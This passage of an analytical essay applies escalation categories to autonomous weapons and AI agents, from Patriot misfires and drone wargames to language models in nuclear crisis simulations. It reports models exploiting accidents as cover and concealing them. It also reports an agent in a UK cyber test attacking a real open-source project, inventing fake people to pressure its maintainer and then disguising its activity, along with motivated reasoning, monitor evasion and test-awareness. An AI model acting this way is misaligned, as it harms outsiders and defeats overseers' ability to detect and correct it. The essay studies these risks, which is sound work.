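| Tripwire bluff | No | Yes | By accident, if a weapon fires at a ship that has stayed outside the line |
| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | No | Inadvertently, because the attacker crosses a line it does not believe in |
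| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | No | Inadvertently or by accident |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable because it leaves the least hidden between the two sides. But it is hard to achieve. A defender can test its weapons thoroughly and still meet a situation in combat that the tests didn't cover, and it has good reason to keep the details of its software secret.

An enemy may also misread why a state has switched to autonomous operation. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) found that remotely operated combat vehicles were easier for an opponent to exploit than fully autonomous ones. A commander whose radio links are failing might therefore switch to autonomy just to keep the vehicles working. The enemy sees the same switch whether the commander wants to frighten it or to get around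 its jamming.

The switch may therefore be an escalation before anything fires. If the other side treats it as crossing a threshold, the escalation is deliberate when the player who made the switch expected that reaction, and inadvertent when the player regarded the switch as a technical precaution.

### The setting and the shot

The shots need to be classified separately. They are arguably inadvertent, because a player who lets weapons fire without approval wants them to attack whatever fits their instructions. If the weapons do so, and the target matters more to the enemy than the player realised, the player's intended act has crossed a line the player did not see. The player did not choose the particular target or moment, but, as with a mine, the classification depends on the kind of result the player meant the weapon to produce.

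The argument for calling them accidental is that a weapon can follow its instructions and still do something its commanders never wanted. This happened with the Patriot, a highly automated American air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

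The Patriot's software used broad criteria to recognise radar-homing missiles, and the Tornado met them, so the battery could destroy an ally's plane without any part malfunctioning. The shootdowns did not cause escalation, because Britain was very unlikely to retaliate against the United States. If the same criteria had led a Patriot battery to shoot down a neutral country's aircraft, that would have been just as unintended, but the country might have taken it for an attack.

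An article in The Forge, an Australian defence website, cites a case in which the other side took a mistake for a deliberate attack. On 3 July 1988, eleven weeks after Operation Praying Mantis, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Iranian leaders called it deliberate. According to the article, the ship's automated Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing and that the crew had misread the data. The case is therefore a better example of people mishandling a machine's output than of a machine choosing the wrong target.

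The 2020 report's wording suggests that RAND was not applying the 2008 definition strictly. It says that past cases of "inadvertent engagement" of friendly or civilian targets by autonomous systems may hold lessons about technical accidents. In the 2008 study, attacks on misidentified targets are a standard cause of accidental escalation. The later report seems to use "inadvertent" in its everyday sense of "unintended", which covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation.

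The US Defense Department calls such events unintended engagements. It issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Designers must reduce the chance and limit the consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commanders intended, it should stop or ask an operator before continuing.

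An unintended engagement that crosses a threshold is accidental escalation. But the term "unintended engagement" does not cover inadvertent escalation. If commanders want a radar destroyed and the weapon destroys it, the engagement is intended, even if the radar turns out to be part of the enemy's nuclear warning network. A weapon could therefore meet the directive's standard and still lead to a nuclear crisis.

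CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary of research for the US Navy, draws a similar distinction. It says that uncrewed systems make inadvertent escalation more likely because nobody has settled where the thresholds are. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, while the United States said the drone had sovereign immunity and the seizure was unlawful. The systems also make accidental escalation more likely, according to the summary, because they may be unreliable and could, for instance, stray into sensitive territory.

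CNA adds that autonomous systems may need entirely new ways to interpret a commander's intent. Commanders normally explain the purpose of their orders so that subordinates can adapt when plans fail. A lieutenant ordered to hold a strait without starting a war might let a confused enemy patrol boat turn around. An autonomous weapon will do so only if its designers have found a way to build in that purpose. Otherwise it may follow its orders exactly and still act against its leaders' wishes, much as soldiers do when they misunderstand what their leaders want.

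In a harder example from Laird, an enemy reduces its attacks, hoping to make room for talks. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity treat the lull as an opening and intensify their attacks. The weapons behave identically whatever the leaders on their side intended, but the new attack is accidental if those leaders would have welcomed talks, and inadvertent if they wanted to keep up the pressure and did not realise that the enemy was offering a pause.

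One way to classify the escalation is to imagine showing the commander the target just before the weapon fires, without any new information about the enemy. If the commander would have approved the shot without seeing the danger, the escalation is inadvertent. If the commander would have said that the order didn't mean this, it is accidental. If the commander would have seen the danger and approved the shot anyway, it is deliberate.

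Wong's remark that the machines did things people did not expect fits either of RAND's unintended mechanisms. People also could not manage the machines, which suggests that they would have stopped some of the shots if they could, and this points towards accident. RAND's label is most convincing for shots that the players would have approved at the time and regretted only when they saw the reaction.

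### Posen's causes in the age of AI

Some of the risk from military AI is of inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI strengthens all three causes in Posen's theory of how a conventional war can turn nuclear.

AI can aggravate the security dilemma by making conventional weapons better at finding the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a rival relies on to survive a first strike. The rival may also fear a capability that does not exist. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often based on outdated or inaccurate projections.

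Commanders may understand a conflict less clearly even as they receive more data, because they have less time to absorb it, some of it is false, and people under pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. Militaries that already prefer to attack will also have faster and more precise weapons for striking command networks, which in some countries serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

Laird describes how this could happen in about 2030. Russia has invaded part of the Baltic region, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so Moscow may react as Posen feared the Soviet Union would. Every weapon hits its intended target, so the danger comes from NATO's plan. Crewed aircraft carrying out the same plan could also cause it, though perhaps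 more slowly.

The two fictional wars in Johnson's 2025 policy note are less clear cases. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. AI systems on both sides misclassify routine manoeuvres as preparations to attack and recommend or trigger stronger measures, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, China invades Taiwan, and the AI system on an American ship misclassifies a reconnaissance flight by Chinese drones as an attack and destroys several of them. China's systems recommend a nuclear demonstration, which takes place before human operators fully understand the situation.

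Under RAND's definitions, the collision is accidental, and so is the American ship's attack if its commanders did not want it to fire on reconnaissance drones. The nuclear demonstration is deliberate if Chinese leaders had authorised such a reply in advance, and accidental if they had not. Like any nuclear launch, it cannot be inadvertent under these definitions. Johnson accepts that the categories overlap, and in his 2021 article he groups inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation as "unintentional".

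The scenarios also depend on people failing to act. Forty-eight hours is a long time compared with the two minutes between drone exchanges in the earlier calculation, and leaders could use it to telephone each other or order their forces to stop. Johnson answers that the volume and speed of the machines' recommendations would overwhelm the leaders. That might happen, but the scenarios are fiction and cannot show how likely it is.

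### A lost drone and a lost crew

There is better evidence on the narrower question of how people respond when an enemy shoots down one of their aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Each team of three to five played an American military planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In every game, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

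All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia. The teams that lost a drone preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border, and none of them recommended strikes.

Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical conclusions from so few games, but the split would be unlikely to arise by chance. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three in only 1 of 35 possible combinations, or about 3 per cent of the time. He also checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers.

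The teams' discussions suggest some reasons. All four drone teams worried that retaliation could cause unwanted escalation, but so did two of the three teams that had lost a crew. Three of the drone teams worried about looking weak. The clearest difference was that only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and two of those three also wanted to punish Katunia.

Real incidents sometimes follow this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

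The article in The Forge objects that drones encourage leaders to take risks they would avoid with crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. According to the article, Iran would probably not have sent a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg's games could not have produced this sequence because they tested only how an aircraft's owner responds to losing it, and in 2018 the country that shot the drone down struck next.

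Leaders who use drones more boldly may lose some of the benefit of retaliating less often. In an invented example, a country loses one crewed aircraft a year to enemy fire and answers with air strikes half the time. If it switches to drones and loses ten a year, it must retaliate for fewer than one loss in twenty to launch fewer strikes than before. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could also wear out a government's patience, especially if it has few drones.

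Lin-Greenberg's finding does not refute Johnson's argument, because the two concern different kinds of decision. In Lin-Greenberg's games, the drones were unarmed, remotely piloted targets, and people had half an hour to decide how to respond. Johnson worries about weapons that do the shooting and leave people little time to think. RAND's game supports Lin-Greenberg in one respect, since the first human deaths changed how the players behaved.

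A government could try to keep this restraint by programming its weapons to retaliate for the loss of a drone only with human approval. That would have prevented the imaginary war between Red and Blue over a drone that the wind blew across the border. But an enemy that learned of the rule could shoot down one drone after another, knowing that there would be no retaliation until a person had time to approve it.

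## Learned behaviour: language models in simulated crises and AI agents on real networks

An engineer can read a rule that drones must wait for a person before retaliating. If the drones retaliate anyway, the engineer can check whether the rule was missing, badly worded or faithfully followed. Investigators could likewise check the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles, which the British Tornado happened to meet.

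A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its behaviour in training instead of following hand-written rules of this kind. Its developers train it to continue huge amounts of human text, then train it further on feedback about which answers are good. The result is a vast set of numbers that together generate the behaviour, and an engineer cannot search them for the rule that permitted a particular step. Users still give the model written instructions, but it also learns how to interpret them in training.

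An engineer could have checked an automatic launch by Perimeter against the written launch condition. When a language model takes an unexpected step, people can only compare it with what they asked for and how the model had behaved before, which is roughly how armies judge soldiers.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

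One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory.

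The models differed in how closely their actions matched their signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels they went further than its signals in most cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2's did so about three quarters of the time, and when they didn't match, they were more likely to fall short of the signal than to exceed it.

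No model ever chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up, and Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. But the set-up encouraged this, because escalating was a good way to gain territory and in one scenario the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The games are therefore better evidence of how these models respond to such prompts than of how often they would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

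### Accidents that rivals took for intent

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three rungs higher. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The affected side learned that the step was unintended, but its rival saw only the action.

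Accidents happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the affected models to consider telling their rivals, but none did. Some tried to take advantage of the confusion instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a nuclear move it now wanted to make on purpose. In another, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was.

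The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of attributing other people's behaviour to their character when circumstances caused it.

That may be too harsh on the models, because in a game with so much bluffing it was usually reasonable to assume that a rival had acted on purpose. Suppose that accidents happen on a tenth of turns and always take a side beyond what it signalled. If that side deliberately exceeds its signal on 60 per cent of the other turns, only about 16 per cent of the excesses are accidents. If it does so on only 5 per cent of them, about 69 per cent are accidents. A state that normally does what it announces therefore has a better chance of persuading others that an accident was unintended.

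Two of the accidents ended in all-out nuclear war. In one game GPT-5.2, losing as a deadline approached, chose several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned these into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. In the other game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and the rule again raised it to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, although the main text shows that it was not. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game.

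### Who decided?

The design treats a model's own choice as deliberate and the random substitution as accidental, though no human leader decided on either. This distinction works inside the game because the model plays the leader and answers to nobody. GPT-5.2's tactical strikes were deliberate escalation by the fictional state, and the last step to all-out war was accidental.

If a real government gave a model the same authority, the responsible leaders would be the people who put it in charge. They might be as horrified by the model's own choice as by the random one. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he is more concerned with their growing use in advising the people who make them. A leader who follows a model's advice has made an ordinary human decision, which analysts can classify by asking the usual questions.

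When a model acts by itself, the type of escalation depends heavily on what its owners knew about it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely escalated to tactical nuclear use and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it did so every time and won three quarters of them. A government that had seen only the games without a deadline might think it was deploying a cautious model. If the model then used nuclear weapons as a deadline approached, the escalation would be accidental, much as when troops do something on purpose that their leaders never wanted. A government that had seen both kinds of game and still put the model in charge of a crisis with a deadline would have accepted that result, so the escalation would be deliberate.

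Test results are weaker evidence of a model's limits than a written rule. Claude repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never did so in 14 games. Payne thinks this limit came from training, since the other two models did reach all-out war. The limit resembles a rule that nobody can read or check for exceptions. A model that destroyed cities in one game out of ten, on average, would still have about a 23 per cent chance of playing 14 games without doing so.

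### Making a model less escalatory

Users can change a model's tendencies without retraining it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested two simple ways to do this in a wargame adapted from Rivera and colleagues. Eight copies of Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they picked from 27 kinds of action, and the researchers scored the results for escalation.

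One method lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. The other added fewer than 50 words to the instructions, which were about 1,800 words long. The table shows the average score per country over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% lower |
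| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% lower |
| Told to think about balancing its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% lower |
| Told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% lower |

Adding a summary of research on escalation to the instructions, instead of a request to think, lowered the score by only about 8 per cent. The request to think about de-escalation worked best and eliminated nuclear actions, whereas the original version had produced about six nuclear actions in ten runs. The countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days under every version.

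Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results do show that careless use made the problem worse, but changing a model's average behaviour does not prohibit any particular action. Ten runs without a nuclear attack are too few to rule out one in the eleventh.

They chose Mistral-7B partly because it had little safety training, which they expected to make its escalation harder to control. Newer models may start out less inclined to escalate, so such instructions may help them less. Many also reason at length by default before answering. But reasoning alone may not help much, since Payne's models wrote out their thoughts on every turn and still escalated, sometimes while noting that they might be underestimating the risks. In Elbaum and Panter's game, what the instructions told the model to think about made a large difference.

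Newer models are also harder to test because they more often recognise a simulation. A model may avoid escalating in a wargame because it has learned to be cautious, or because it recognises that it is being tested.

These findings also affect how to judge the people who deploy a model. If a government knows that an easy change to the instructions would make escalation much less likely and chooses not to make it, it can hardly claim later that the risk was beyond its control.

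### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 an AI model took hostile action outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person approving each one.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Two came from one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press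 the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Several human decisions contributed to this. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought that models with safety training did not need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

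Nobody at AISI had told the agent to deceive anyone or attack the project. If the staff had seen the malicious code just before the agent submitted it, they would certainly have said they had not intended it. That makes the attack an accident by the criterion suggested for autonomous weapons. It was not accidental escalation, because no conflict between states was under way and none followed. However, AISI is a British government body, and it had built and run the test. If the software project had belonged to a hostile country's armed forces, that country would have had some reason to see the incident as a British cyberattack.

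Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents caused by a different kind of mistake. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated and that there was no internet connection, but somebody had misconfigured the system and the connection was real. The models had false information about their targets, like a pilot who bombs a village after being told it is an empty practice range. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose.

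In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. These actions did not lead to a conflict between states either. An American agency can ask an American company what happened and expect an answer, but a foreign ministry that found the same activity on its own website would have less reason to believe the answer if it asked.

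### Telling the model that the target is real

During the AISI test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and often concluded that they were part of the exercise. The model may therefore have attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, better information should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their work and rely on those summaries to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm and whether the task allowed one.

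With about four added statements, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16 statements, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. A section telling it not to attack had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. Fewer models showed this gap when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. The researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing it. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in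 a simulation for its results to mean much.

The people in the replays really were simulated, which is a weakness of the whole experiment. A model that went ahead because it believed they were simulated was right, though perhaps for bad reasons, so the researchers also examined its reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers use such files too, so the file was not evidence either way. Invalid reasons like this always pointed towards the conclusion that let the model continue, that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

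### What counts as recognising a threshold

Escalation by a human leader is deliberate rather than inadvertent if the leader recognised that the act could cross a threshold. If a general agrees that a strike would hit a nuclear warning radar and orders it later that day, historians will call the strike deliberate. By the same standard, Mythos 5 often recognised that its attack would harm a real person, because it gave that answer when asked.

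But the answer shows only that the model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, not that the conclusion played any part in the attack. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

A government can also fail to use what it knows, as when the German army in 1914 knew about Liège and the chancellor did not. But a language model has no separate offices to inspect. The same model produces the answer and the attack, and nobody can yet say with confidence why the answer has so little influence on the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

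An investigator should therefore look for recognition in the reasoning that led to the act, and treat later answers as weaker evidence. But that reasoning can also be misleading. In October 1950 American officials heard Zhou's warning and found reasons to think he was bluffing, and historians can still argue about whether they believed those reasons or only needed a justification for going ahead. It isn't clear that this distinction applies to a model.

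Classifying the escalation usually doesn't require knowing what the model recognised. If an agent does something its leaders never wanted, the escalation is accidental, just as it is when a soldier exceeds orders.

The question matters more for prevention, because the standard remedy for inadvertent escalation is information. In the replays, information about the target changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, while a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A government that relies on agents should therefore not assume that they will avoid a target because they have been told it is sensitive. It needs explicit limits, and barriers that still work if the agents ignore those limits.

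### Agents inside another state's networks

Cyber agents could also cause inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. Schneider's 2026 warning about entangled networks applies to them, and so does Lin's point that attackers often know too little about their targets. An agent that chooses its own route through a network makes both problems worse, because the leaders who sent it may not know where it has been.

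Suppose Red's leaders send an AI agent to copy documents from Blue's air force, which they regard as routine spying. The agent takes the easiest route to the documents, through a server that also carries Blue's warnings of nuclear attack. Blue discovers the intrusion and cannot tell whether Red wanted the documents or was preparing to block the warnings.

If Red's leaders would have approved that route without realising what else the server did, the escalation is inadvertent. If they had wanted the agent to stay out of everything except the document store, it is accidental, because the agent went beyond what they intended. It may be hard to tell afterwards which it was, since leaders who ask for a result and leave the method to a machine often haven't decided which methods they would accept. AISI, for example, had no instruction against deceiving outsiders because it had not thought one was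 needed.

A human spy who found the warning server might stop and ask for instructions. Red could require its agent to do the same, but this would slow the operation, and a model can also wrongly conclude that it needn't ask. Monitoring offers some protection, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can make misconduct harder to catch. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified.

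This argument has not been tested in a real crisis. States have spied on each other's networks for decades, and a discovered intrusion usually leads to protests at most. The danger is greater when two nuclear powers are already fighting and each expects the other to try to disarm it.

### Provocation without a provoker

An agent might also start a fight between two countries that have no connection to it. Suppose Green's government is testing an agent on its own network. The agent strays onto the internet, uses a computer in Red to reach a military system in Blue, and damages that system. Blue traces the attack to Red and retaliates against it. Green's leaders did not want this and may not know about it.

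This can reasonably be called catalytic escalation. As in a false-flag operation, an outsider set off the fight, Blue blamed the wrong country, and Red sees an unprovoked attack.

But Lin's definition seems to require a third party that is trying to provoke the others, and this intent matters in practice. A government that wants a war between its neighbours will hide its part in starting one, and other countries may be able to deter it by threatening punishment. Threats cannot deter Green from something it does not intend, although they may make it more careful. Green also has good reason to confess, since doing so could stop a war it never wanted. It therefore seems better to call the agent's attack an accident and Blue's reply deliberate escalation based on a false belief. The case would become catalytic if Green's leaders found out what was happening and kept quiet because the fight suited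 them.

In a harder version, the clash between Red and Blue is part of the agent's plan rather than a side effect. Green tells an agent to find a way to keep Blue's navy out of a certain strait. The agent fakes a Red attack on Blue somewhere else to draw the navy away. Nobody in Green thought of this or would have approved it. If a Green officer had done the same without orders, the escalation would be catalytic and, for Green's leaders, also unauthorised. There is little reason to classify it differently because a machine made the plan.

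No agent is known to have done anything like this, and setting two states against each other would be much harder than deceiving one programmer. But in the AISI incident, Mythos 5 did use one of the ingredients, deception, without any instruction from AISI to do so. It invented false identities because they seemed useful for finishing its task.

Green's confession would help only if it came in time, and the agent might not help Green make it. When someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. None of Payne's models told a rival about an accident. The people at AISI behaved much better. They stopped the test within about an hour of the alarm, contacted those affected and published a report a week later. But they did not notice the unsanctioned activity until 28 July, three days after it began. The fighting between India and Pakistan in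 May 2025 lasted only four days, so a confession delayed that long could come too late.
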